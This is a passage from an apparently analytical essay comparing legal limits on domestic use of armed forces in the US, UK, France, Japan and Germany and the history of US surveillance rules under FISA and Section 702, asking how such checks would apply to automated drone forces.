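In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit took a stricter view, holding that Trump's claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside any "range of honest judgment" (MyNewsLA, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump's National Guard Deployment to LA Was Unlawful*, 2026). Judge Jennifer Sung, who had joined the unanimous decision of June 2025, wrote the opinion. Judge Mark Bennett, who was also on that earlier panel, dissented, arguing that the court should not have ruled because the administration had wanted to drop its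 appeal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, sees little immediate effect but expects the ruling to matter in later cases because it gives presidents only limited deference and defines rebellion narrowly.

The courts did make the administration give up the troops, which is evidence that law can restrain a president who tests its limits. But that took more than six months, and the appeals court's fuller ruling came more than sixteen months after the deployment began, so a plotter who needed soldiers for a week would have had them. This kind of court review is more like the off switch in Amodei's essay than a distributed veto, because the troops keep working until somebody stops them. Here the government could also have the order to stop suspended by appealing.

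Court orders that applied to one state also left room for the administration to send troops from another. In October 2025 a judge in Oregon blocked the federalization of 200 members of that state's Guard. The administration then sent some of the federalized California Guard members to Oregon, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*. A Ninth Circuit panel suspended the Oregon order two weeks later, with one judge dissenting (*State of Oregon v. Trump*, 2025).

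### The case for a strong presidential power

The administration could rightly point out that federal officers must sometimes enforce laws in places whose leaders dislike those laws. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to send the Army to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce court orders to desegregate the schools. If the governor of Arkansas had held a veto over the deployment, the children would have had to wait. This is a serious objection to any scheme that gives people approval rights without accounting for the possibility that they are the ones breaking the law. The same objection applies to 1876, when federal troops protected voters.

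Government lawyers can also cite some old authority for a protective power. In 1890 the Supreme Court, in the case of a marshal who had killed a man while guarding one of its justices, remarked in passing that a president could surely use soldiers to guard the mail. Five years later, after a railway strike stopped trains across much of the country, the court wrote that the army was at the nation's service if an emergency arose. In a 1971 Justice Department memo, William Rehnquist, the future chief justice, concluded that keeping protesters from blocking federal workers was not law enforcement.

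Breyer answered that neither case had been about a president's power to use troops, and that the Posse Comitatus Act requires an express exception, so an implied power is not enough. He relied mainly on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Harry Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had made its will about soldiers clear. Breyer's practical objection seems even stronger. Tax inspectors and workplace safety officers also face some danger, so a power to protect federal personnel wherever they go would let soldiers accompany almost any federal employee.

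Critics outside the courts worry more that military policing will become routine. Angeloni and Tremitiere, writing for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, argue from American and foreign cases that it tends to escalate unrest, make troops unhappy with their work and draw the armed forces into politics. They accept that soldiers have been necessary in extreme cases, when civilian authorities could not cope. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who decides that a case is extreme, and the Insurrection Act still gives that decision to the president.

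### How the Act would apply to automated forces

The Act applies to people who use part of a listed service to execute the laws. The offender would usually be the commander or official who gave the order. A drone cannot commit the crime, but the statute covers "any part of" the Army and does not require that part to be human. On a natural reading, a general who sent the Army's armed drones to clear a square would be using part of the Army just as much as one who sent a platoon. *Dreyer* offers some support, because the court treated a search as military involvement in policing even though the Navy investigator had used software to scan computers across Washington State.

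The Act would no longer cover the drones if the Department of Homeland Security owned and operated them, or if a state's Guard flew them under the governor's command. Moving two hundred drones into a civilian agency might take only a transfer form and new passwords, while moving a battalion of soldiers would mean discharging, rehiring and retraining hundreds of people.

The courts' tests would also be awkward to apply. If an Army drone watched a crowd and passed its observations to the police, this would closely resemble the Air Force's lawful report on an unidentified aircraft, even if the drone tracked ten thousand people at once. The phrase "detect, monitor, and report" in the June 10 email describes such a drone fairly well. Breyer also considered it significant that soldiers had outnumbered the agents they were supposed to support, but that comparison is less informative when one operator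 controls fifty machines.

Willfulness could also be harder to prove. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous system to protect a federal courthouse, and the system closes the surrounding streets and holds anyone who tries to pass. The commander could say that nobody ordered a police operation. Software logs might be better evidence than a general's memory, if a court could obtain them. In Los Angeles, the proof came from slides, emails and testimony, most of which existed because the government had to instruct thousands of people.

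The Act also relied mostly on those people for enforcement, if the Congressional Research Service is right about the role of self-restraint. Their restraint was already weak in 2025, when the troops manned the roadblocks as ordered. An automated task force would still need someone in General Sherman's job, but a president could choose that one person carefully.

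## Separation by civilian request: military aid in the United Kingdom, France and Japan

The Posse Comitatus Act starts with a ban and then makes exceptions. Many other democracies let the army act at home only if a civilian authority asks for help and ordinary means have proved inadequate. Lawyers call this aid to the civil power. Soldiers may guard a railway station or even confront a crowd, as long as a police chief, governor or minister has asked for them and remains responsible for the task.

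Because the request involves a second person, the arrangement somewhat resembles a distributed veto. It works best against a general who wants to police the capital, since a general cannot make the request, and less well against a president or prime minister who already controls the officials who can.

### The United Kingdom

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Operations* (2022), the manual for such missions, requires an authority to show that there is a definite need and a clear task, and that it has ruled out help from neighboring services, private firms and volunteers. The authority must also either lack a capability that would be unreasonable or very expensive to build, or be unable to get enough of it in time. After two storms in the winter of 2015–16, for example, army engineers surveyed Cumbria's roads because local contractors could not check them all quickly. Defense ministers can waive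 the criteria in exceptional circumstances, such as a major national event or a catastrophe.

In the United Kingdom, two ministers normally have to agree to a request for military aid. For a hospital's request, these are the health minister and the defense minister, according to NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid*. The department that asks usually pays. The Ministry of Defence admits that this aid increasingly detracts from its own work, which gives it a reason to turn down weak requests. It would have less reason to do so if it could send drones that were not needed for other work.

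Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reported between 123 and 157 requests a year from 2016 to 2019, and 550 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In a sudden disaster, a local commander may help without asking anybody. According to the manual, this commander could be a private soldier if nobody more senior is there. The exception covers only the response to the disaster.

In the United Kingdom, a deployment can rest on any of three legal bases. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Under the Emergency Powers Act 1964, two members of the Defence Council, the body that runs the armed forces, can order soldiers to do urgent civilian work, such as driving ambulances during a strike. The third basis is the royal prerogative, old powers of the Crown that ministers use without a statute. It covers "military"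 work, a term with no legal definition. Most requests for such work come from the police, the border force and customs. The tasks most likely to involve force therefore usually rest on the prerogative, over which Parliament has the least control.

It is also unclear whether ministers legally need a request before they can use the prerogative. In 1988 the Court of Appeal held that the Crown has a prerogative power to keep the peace, in a case about supplying riot equipment to police forces whose local supervisors had objected. The case did not concern troops, but a government that wanted to send them without a request would probably cite it.

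British soldiers deployed at home have few special rights and the same powers of arrest as any other citizen. They carry weapons only if their orders explicitly allow it. A soldier who breaks the law can face criminal charges, which is a serious restraint in principle, but prosecutors rarely charged soldiers during the long deployment in Northern Ireland, which included Bloody Sunday in 1972.

Operation Temperer is the standing plan for armed support after a terrorist attack. The government drew it up in 2015, after the attacks in Paris that January. According to the Home Office's *Operation Temperer Factsheet* (2024), about 1,500 troops stand at heightened readiness, and the police decide whether the troops are needed. Soldiers always work alongside armed police officers and under their command. Under the manual, however, soldiers remain under military command at all times. Forces News,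 a military news service, likewise reports that the civil authority controls the situation while the troops stay in their own chain of command. Presumably the police choose the task and army officers give the orders, but a soldier would have little time to work that out if a police inspector and a captain disagreed.

The government has used the plan twice, after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017 and after the Parsons Green attack that September. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017) announced a three-day withdrawal from the first deployment less than a week after the bombing. In the second deployment, most of the soldiers guarded sites that armed police normally protect, which freed the police for public places.

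### France

France has relied on written requests since the Revolution, when laws of 1791 made civilian officials responsible for public order and left generals in charge only of their troops. The modern rule appears in the Ministère de la Défense's report to parliament, *Conditions d'emploi des armées lorsqu'elles interviennent sur le territoire national* (2016). No armed force except the gendarmerie, a military police force, may act on French soil for defense or civil security needs without a legal requisition. A requisition is a formal demand for troops, usually from a prefect, the national government's representative in a region or department.

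The wording of the requisition determines how much force the soldiers may use. CICDE's *Emploi des armées sur le territoire national* (2016), the work of the armed forces' doctrine center, describes three kinds:

- A general requisition asks for a set of resources at a given place and time. Soldiers may use force only in self-defense.
- A particular requisition names the units and the mission, and it can authorize force beyond self-defense.
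- A special complementary requisition can, on certain conditions, let soldiers who are keeping order use their weapons when they are not defending themselves.

A prefect who wants soldiers to be able to fire on a crowd must therefore state this in a signed document. This requirement deters an official who expects to face a judge, and it would work just as well if the prefect were requesting machines instead of soldiers.

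French rules have also traditionally set the order in which officials should call on the forces. The departmental gendarmerie, which polices the countryside, comes first, the mobile gendarmerie second, and the regular army, navy and air force last. The mobile gendarmerie is a constabulary force whose members are soldiers who live in barracks but are trained and equipped for crowd control. A French government that runs short of police can send them instead of infantry.

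This middle force is hard to classify under a rule that depends on which institution is acting. A guide from the Gendarmerie nationale quotes its legal definition as an armed force established to see that the laws are carried out, which is almost exactly what the Posse Comitatus Act forbids the American army to do. In 2009 France moved the gendarmerie from the defense minister's authority to the interior minister's. Under the same reform, which a Sénat report examined as a bill, the government can use the force best suited to controlling crowds without a written requisition.

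When regular troops are used at home, the interior minister defines the result to achieve, and the chief of the defense staff decides on the mission, the troops and the duration, with the defense minister's agreement, according to the État-major des armées' *Directive interarmées sur l'emploi de la force* (2010). The soldiers come under ordinary criminal law at home, so they may use force mainly in self-defense or out of necessity. Abroad, a special provision can excuse them for lethal force beyond self-defense. The Ministère de la Défense advised in 2016 against applying that provision at home unless France was ready to show that an armed conflict was under way on its soil. It supported a narrower rule for stopping a gunman during a killing spree, which parliament adopted that June and broadened in 2017.

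The requirement for a civilian request is a weaker check than it appears, because the request can start with the president or the prime minister instead of an official who needs help. Under a 2010 instruction, a decision by either of them to deploy the large domestic contingent counts as a legal requisition, and the prefects then write their own requisitions on that basis. The government can dismiss prefects at will, so one who refused to write the requisition could lose the post the same day.

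The French parliament has little role in domestic deployments. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must tell parliament about a military intervention abroad within three days and needs its approval to continue past four months. The Ministère de la Défense notes that Article 35 does not cover deployments at home. Parliament must vote after twelve days if the government declares a state of siege, which gives police powers to the military, or a state of emergency, which strengthens the civilian authorities. But the government can put thousands of soldiers on the streets without declaring either. France therefore requires more parliamentary approval for foreign operations than for domestic ones, the opposite of the domestic-only reply.

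### Operation Sentinelle

France used this freedom heavily after the attacks of January 2015. Operation Sentinelle began on January 12 and soon had 10,000 soldiers guarding synagogues, stations and other likely targets. By December some 70,000 had served in it. Average daily strength peaked at 7,806 in 2016 and fell to 2,749 in 2022, according to *Chiffres de l'opération Sentinelle*, the government's answer to a written question in the Assemblée nationale.

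The operation was still running in October 2025. *Préparation et emploi des forces* (Santiago, 2025), a budget report by a member of the National Assembly, put the permanent deployment at 3,000 soldiers, with another 4,000 on alert and 3,000 in strategic reserve. Britain's first Temperer deployment ended within days because the police soon stopped needing it, whereas France has considered ordinary means insufficient for more than ten years.

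Sentinelle's purpose has also widened. In the 2023 answer, the government described the operation as exclusively a response to militarized terrorism, but said that nearly 80 percent of the soldiers' activity involved public order or helping people in difficulty. Almost all their counter-terrorism interventions dealt with abandoned packages (90 percent) or drones (10 percent). In March 2019, the government had Sentinelle soldiers guard buildings during the "yellow vest" protests so that more police could face the crowds. Santiago reports that since the summer of 2025 the official remit has included support against illegal immigration, security at major events and disaster relief. The army also plans to let local commanders commit troops already on the ground more quickly in exceptional circumstances.

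None of this resembles a coup. Sentinelle soldiers used force 80 times in 2021 and 2022 combined, 14 of those times to protect themselves, which is very little for thousands of armed people on patrol. But passersby have grown used to the soldiers, which is useful to anyone plotting a coup. If soldiers had been outside parliament for years, the plotter would not have to explain why they were there.

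### Japan

Japan's constitution renounces war, and the country's army, navy and air force are called the Self-Defense Forces. The Self-Defense Forces Act of 1954 lets them restore order at home through a "public security operation", which can start in two ways.

Under Article 78, the prime minister can order the operation without a request when the ordinary police cannot keep order in an emergency, including "indirect aggression", meaning unrest that a foreign power has stirred up. The prime minister must seek the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament, within twenty days, or at its next session if it is not sitting. If the Diet refuses, the troops must withdraw. Under Article 81, the governor of a prefecture can request troops after consulting the local public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the police. The prime minister then decides whether to send them. The Diet does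 not vote, but the governor must report to the prefecture's assembly afterward.

Soldiers in these operations follow the law on police powers, and they need an order from their commander to use weapons except in self-defense. The Act also gives them some authority that police lack, such as the authority to use weapons against a violent crowd when nothing else will stop it.

No prime minister is known to have ordered a public security operation since the law took effect. When a cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, army chemical units decontaminated the trains under the rules for disaster relief. The power has probably gone unused more because of postwar distrust of the military and a capable riot police than because of strict conditions, since Article 78 leaves the judgment to the prime minister.

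In 1960, Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pressed Munenori Akagi, the head of the Defense Agency, to send in the Self-Defense Forces against protesters. Huge crowds had gathered around the Diet that spring to oppose a revised security treaty with the United States, which Kishi had forced through the lower house. On June 15, four days before President Eisenhower was due in Tokyo, protesters broke into the grounds, and a student, Michiko Kanba, died in the clash with police.

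Akagi refused. He later said he had argued that armed soldiers might kill fellow Japanese and turn the public against a force that was only six years old, while unarmed soldiers would do no better than the police. His account flatters him, but it is clear that no troops came. Kishi called off Eisenhower's visit on June 16 and announced a week later that he would resign.

Legally, Akagi could not have stopped the deployment. The prime minister had supreme command on behalf of the cabinet and could dismiss any minister at will, so Kishi could have fired Akagi, appointed a more willing successor and signed the order. With his party divided and only a few days left before the visit, he evidently thought it was not worth it. This is good evidence that one well-placed person can block a deployment without a formal veto, as long as replacing that person would be slow or politically damaging. But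 Akagi argued that soldiers would either risk killing people or be useless. Machines that could clear a street without killing anyone would have given Kishi a third option and made Akagi's case much weaker.

### Germany's stricter text

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, comes closer to the American ban. Apart from defense, the armed forces may act only where the constitution expressly permits it. A state can ask for their help after a natural disaster or a very serious accident. The federal government can also use them to help the police guard civilian property and fight "organized and militarily armed" insurgents, a description that excludes peaceful crowds of any size. It can do so only if the police are not enough and the existence or democratic order of the country or a state is in danger. The troops must stop if either the Bundestag, the elected parliament, or the Bundesrat, the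 chamber of state governments, demands it.

The Constitutional Court has since interpreted these clauses, most famously in its ruling on hijacked aircraft. It accepts military action against terrorism only in extreme emergencies. According to the Ministère de la Défense, no German government had used this option by 2016.

### Who could block a deployment

The table compares the four systems for regular troops, leaving out the gendarmerie.

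| | Who asks | Who approves | Who commands | Weapons rules | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Police or another civil authority, through its minister | A defense minister | The military chain; police lead under Temperer | Armed only by explicit order; ordinary criminal law | Courts; Parliament for emergency regulations |
| France | A prefect, though the president or prime minister can decide instead | The president or prime minister, for the large contingent | The chief of the defense staff | Mainly self-defense, unless the requisition allows more | Courts; parliament only in a state of siege or emergency |
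| Japan | A governor, or nobody | The prime minister | The prime minister, through the defense minister | Police rules, with added powers against violent crowds | The Diet, or a prefecture's assembly after a governor's request |
| Germany | A state after a disaster; nobody for an insurgency | The federal government | The defense minister | Military weapons only against armed insurgents or in an extreme emergency | Either chamber can end an insurgency deployment; Constitutional Court |

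If a head of government wants soldiers on the streets at short notice, a distributed veto depends on the people who must agree first and whom the head of government cannot simply dismiss.

In the United Kingdom, the police chief who makes the request is the only participant in the authorization who is independent of the prime minister, who can dismiss the two ministers involved at will. The police chief's role rests mainly on policy and custom, so a determined prime minister might remove even this check.

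France does not require a request from an independent civilian official, because the president's decision counts as the requisition. Japan has such a requirement when the request comes from an elected governor, but a prime minister who expects the governor to refuse can use Article 78 and act without a request. Germany also has no independent requester for an insurgency, since the chancellor's own cabinet decides. Coalition partners could still object, and dismissing them might bring down the government.

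More people have a say once troops are deployed. The Diet can end an Article 78 operation, and either German chamber can end a deployment against insurgents, much like the off switch in Amodei's essay. The German check is stronger because the Bundesrat represents state governments that the chancellor did not choose, and because it can act without waiting for the government to request approval. A Japanese prime minister can use troops for up to twenty days before asking the Diet for approval, which is longer than Kishi would have needed in June 1960.

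The American militia law of 1792 was stricter about prior approval than any of these four systems, because it required a judge to agree first.

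## Separation by person and purpose: foreign and domestic intelligence

In 1978, American national security law again required a judge's prior approval, this time to restrain intelligence agencies. Since then the agencies have followed one set of authorization rules for foreigners and another for Americans, often using the same cables, databases and analysts for both. This is probably the longest modern test of applying two sets of rules to shared tools, and it is unusually well documented.

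### From the 1947 ban to the surveillance court

The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and denied it any "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal-security functions". Some members of Congress feared that the agency would become an American Gestapo. The CIA was to work abroad, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handled spies and subversives at home. But the Act also made the CIA's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. That duty applied inside the United States as well, and the agency later cited it to justify spying on Americans.

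In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, so the CIA set up Operation CHAOS to find out. The operation eventually held files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 people and organizations. Officials could call this foreign intelligence because the question was about foreigners, but answering it meant watching American students. The agency repeatedly told the White House that it had found no significant foreign direction, but was asked each time to look harder.

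Press reports led the Senate to investigate the intelligence agencies in 1975, through a committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and that the FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. and tried to wreck lawful political groups. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had for decades obtained copies of international telegrams from three companies. The program began as a search for foreign messages, but the NSA later used it to look for the names of antiwar activists. Church warned on television about this kind of retasking, saying that the NSA's capability "at any time could be turned around on the American people".

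In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that the president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but it left open whether he needs one to wiretap foreign powers. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, under which the government must show a judge of a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The rule covers wiretaps inside the United States and has an exception for emergencies.

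The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government, but it sometimes refuses requests. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), in January 2025 the court rejected an FBI request to use a classified technique. The FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each place the FBI wanted to monitor. Individual orders of this kind covered about 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were U.S. persons, chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents.

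### The wall

A criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a crime, whereas a FISA order mainly requires a link to a foreign power. A prosecutor without enough evidence for a criminal wiretap might therefore seek a FISA order instead. To prevent this, a senior official had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was foreign intelligence.

In 1980 a federal appeals court ruling on a wiretap from before FISA held that the government could wiretap without an ordinary warrant only while foreign intelligence was its primary purpose. Other courts applied this primary-purpose test to surveillance under FISA. Justice Department lawyers then worried that frequent contact between intelligence agents and prosecutors would look like proof that the purpose had changed.

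In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for such contacts. Agents could still tell prosecutors about serious crimes, but they had to involve the department's intelligence lawyers, and prosecutors could not direct the surveillance. The separation soon became much stricter than the procedures required. The intelligence lawyers acted as gatekeepers, and many FBI agents came to believe that they could not even talk to criminal investigators in their own bureau. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications to the surveillance court, several of which had misdescribed how well the FBI kept intelligence and criminal investigations apart. The court then tightened the rules further.

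In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search. The investigator replied that "someday someone will die". Less than two weeks later, al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules and that the investigator could lawfully have taken part. The CIA had also known since early 2000 that al-Mihdhar held an American visa, and no wall prevented it from telling the FBI promptly. The caution that grew up around the written rules was therefore more to blame than the rules themselves. A veto on domestic force could cause a similar problem if officers who were unsure which rules applied held back help that the law allowed.

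Six weeks after the attacks, Congress used the Patriot Act to change "the purpose" to "a significant purpose." The surveillance court tried to preserve part of the wall in May 2002, and the government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had never heard a case. That November its three judges ruled that the 1978 law had never required the wall. Prosecution could now be the main aim if the government also had a real foreign intelligence aim. The government still could not use FISA solely to prosecute someone, or mainly to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence. Because the government was the only party and had won, nobody could take the case to the Supreme Court.

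### Foreigners as targets, Americans in the results

After September 11, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international communications without the surveillance court's approval. The press revealed the program in 2005. Congress then passed a temporary law and, in 2008, Section 702 of FISA, which gave much of this surveillance a legal basis but limited the targets to foreigners abroad. It works in four steps:

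1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the surveillance court. These list categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, along with rules for handling the data. The court reviews the categories and the rules but does not approve individual targets.
2. An analyst selects a phone number or email address. The user must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have foreign intelligence information.
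3. American communications companies hand over the target's messages. If the target writes to a cousin in Ohio, the agency also gets the cousin's side of the conversation, which officials call incidental collection.
4. Analysts at the FBI, the CIA, the NSA or the National Counterterrorism Center can later search their own agency's stored messages for the cousin's name or number, without a warrant.

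The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, almost 600 times as many as under individual FISA orders. This system resembles the domestic-only reply, with quick approval for foreign targets and a judge's order for targets at home. The difficulty comes at the fourth step, when an agency uses information it collected with quick approval to learn about someone protected by the requirement for a judge's order.

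Under Section 702, a target must pass tests of person, place and purpose. The law also forbids "reverse targeting", or targeting a foreigner abroad in order to spy on a particular person in the United States. But the agencies cannot tell a user's citizenship from an email address, so they often have to rely on presumptions. They can at least correct a mistake by deleting the messages.

The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of the targets, or roughly 10,500. This does limit the FBI's access, as the government says, but those targets are the ones relevant to the FBI's own national security investigations, so their messages are presumably more likely than other targets' messages to involve people in the United States.

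### How often the FBI searches for Americans

The table gives the number of U.S. person terms that the FBI used to search Section 702 data. The first two figures come from The Record, a cybersecurity news service, and the other three come from ODNI.

| Twelve months to November | Search terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One hacking investigation added a huge batch of searches for possible victims |
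| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year in which FBI users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data |
| 2023 | 57,094 | A court opinion describing misuse became public |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress wrote stricter search rules into law |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under that law |

In its fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the government points to the 94 percent drop from 2022 to 2025. ODNI calls the latest rise slight, although it was about 34 percent.

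These figures count search terms, not people or searches. Since its report covering 2022, the FBI has removed duplicates, so an email address counts once even if agents search for it a hundred times. Under the older method, the 2021 figure was as high as 3.4 million. One person can account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If agents search fifty terms as a batch and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty.

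Some searches may also be missing from the counts, because auditors can't count searches that left no record. According to WIRED, as retold in VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the legally required approvals, written reasons or records. California Insider quotes a congressman who told the House in June that the FBI "has no idea" how many such searches it ran last year, though he may be exaggerating.

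The misuse affected people across American politics. The FBI searched for information on January 6 defendants, on the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and on a member of the House Intelligence Committee. According to a surveillance court opinion, the searches included 133 people arrested during the 2020 unrest and a batch of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms in that batch had enough of a connection to foreign influence to justify a search. The FBI could run all these searches without a new surveillance system because the messages were already in the database.

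### The 2024 law

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Instead, the new law required FBI staff to write down a reason for such searches and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. It also required the Justice Department to audit each of these FBI searches within 180 days, and it banned most searches that only look for evidence of a crime. All the approvers work for the executive branch, so the approval requirement falls well short of an independent veto.

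The same law widened what the agencies may collect by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it required many more businesses with access to communications equipment to cooperate. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the first certification for drugs because two agencies' rules did not protect U.S. persons explicitly enough. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April, after a delay of seven weeks. This is a fair example of prior review improving a program without stopping it.

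### Courts and Congress in 2025 and 2026

In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal district court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that searching this data for an American's messages ordinarily requires a warrant. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the agencies have continued such searches, according to *Decoding 702*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI was following its search rules better than before, but called continued oversight "critical".

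Congress then failed to agree on another renewal. In April 2026 some 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block a longer extension, PBS reports, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. The House later voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension without a warrant requirement, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). That bill, which also contained an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, did not become law, and Congress passed a 45-day extension.

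In June, President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence (DNI), and Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while he was in line to oversee it. Some Republican leaders were uneasy too. "We don't need a weaponized DNI," Senate Majority Leader John Thune said, according to NPR (McDaniel, 2026). Many of these legislators had supported Section 702 for years, so their confidence in its safeguards evidently depended on who would run the program.

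Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved new certifications on March 17. By law, these last a full year even if the statute expires. The Brennan Center, which favors a warrant requirement, notes that the court settled this point in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply during an earlier lapse. Defense One (2026) reported that it was less clear whether agencies could add new targets.

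Perversely, the lapse also ended some of the program's protections while the program itself continued. Congress had set both to expire on the same date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, the lapse repealed all of FISA's Title VII, including Sections 703 to 705. Two of those sections had required an individual court order to target a U.S. person overseas. Without them, such Americans seem to be protected mainly by an executive order, which requires the attorney general's approval and which a president can change.

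The surveillance court's March opinion, which criticized the filters, remained secret. The government had 180 days to review it for release, and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the deadline passed on September 13. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. Congress was debating the search rules while the public could not read the most recent judicial assessment of them.

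In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, some members wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, and more than 25 civil society groups objected to this without a proper debate. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, whether or not Congress restores the law.

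### The cost of a wall and the cost of reuse

Foreign plots can reach the United States. A terrorist who plans an attack in Yemen and then flies to Boston comes under domestic rules when he lands, and the agency that knows about him may have no power to arrest him. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary, relies on Section 702. That figure strongly supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is little evidence of the value of searching those messages for information about Americans without a warrant.

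ODNI has a better argument for the searches themselves. They collect nothing new, and they can help the FBI warn a company that foreign hackers have attacked it. They can also clear a traveler whose name resembles a terrorist's. At least 786 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, while 3,934 related to targets or subjects of FBI investigations.

Critics reply that lawful collection does not make every later use lawful. The government needs no warrant for these messages because its target is a foreigner abroad. If it then searches them to investigate the cousin in Ohio, it avoids the warrant it would have needed to wiretap her. EFF also disputes the word "incidental", because anyone who designs such a system knows it will gather Americans' messages. The groups also want Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from brokers,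 because agencies could otherwise easily get around a warrant rule that way.

Much of the disagreement is about how many investigations a warrant rule would slow down. If every search term the FBI used in 2025 had needed a court order, the surveillance court would have faced more than twenty times its usual number of individual orders. But The Record cites figures showing that only about 28 percent of the searches returned anything. Requiring a warrant only to read the results, as the SAFE Act reform bill proposed in 2024, would therefore have produced about 2,000 applications at most. Exceptions for emergencies and consenting victims would have reduced the number further.

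A warrant also requires probable cause, which an investigator following a new tip often lacks. Investigators would lose some leads, and outsiders cannot tell how many because most of the evidence is classified. The history of the wall makes this a serious worry. Still, a warrant rule would block less than the wall did, since agents could still share what they knew about foreign targets.

### What carries over to armed force

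A fleet of armed drones used both at home and abroad would have some of the same weaknesses as the Section 702 database. Only rules and software settings would separate the two missions, and officials could change those without buying new equipment. Settings can also help, however. Years of training had not prevented misuse of Section 702 data, but the FBI's searches fell sharply after it required users to select that data in order to search it. This is some evidence for making drones unable to fire at home by default.

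The exceptions have also tended to widen after a crisis and remain wide afterward. The attacks of 2001 led to the looser purpose test and, indirectly, to Section 702, and the overdose epidemic led to the drug provision of 2024. Drug trafficking is ordinarily a police matter, but Congress amended the definition of foreign intelligence to include international trafficking. A similar amendment could exempt a domestic operation from a veto.

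The comparison with military force is limited because intelligence can be copied. The NSA can give the FBI a copy of a message without losing its own, and the person who wrote it will probably never know. If a government moves two hundred drones from the front to the capital, it has two hundred fewer at the front, and people in the capital can see them. The military loss is small, though, when the country is at peace.

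Improper searches are also easier to remedy than improper uses of force. An auditor who finds an improper search five months later can order the FBI to delete the results, and a court can keep them out of a trial. Neither can undo a shooting, so review after 180 days may be tolerable for searches but would be nearly useless for armed force.

The best argument against the wall, that investigators needed to know what other investigators knew, is weaker when applied to weapons. The NSA can warn police in Boston without the army giving them armed drones, so a state could strictly separate its forces and still share information. But this arrangement would leave a gap in the veto. Anyone who wanted to use drones against opponents at home would first need to know who and where those opponents were, and they could find out both by searching stored messages before there was a drone launch for the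 judge to refuse.

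## Cases where the line between domestic and external force is disputed

A judge can refuse a drone launch only if someone has first classified it as domestic. Most operations are easy to classify because the tests based on place, person, function and institution agree, but in the cases below they conflict.

| Operation | Place | Person | Function | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US soldiers arrest a migrant just outside a military zone on the Mexican border | Domestic | External | Disputed | External |
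| The US military destroys a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean | External | External | Disputed | External |
| A US drone kills an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen | External | Domestic | Disputed | External |
| A German fighter jet shoots down a hijacked airliner over Germany | Domestic | Mixed | Disputed | External |

A veto that covered only the police would not apply in any of these four cases, because soldiers or the CIA use the force in each. Where the force is used always settles whether it is domestic or external. Its function is always disputed, because that depends on how somebody describes the operation, and that person often wants it to go ahead.

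### Arrests at the border

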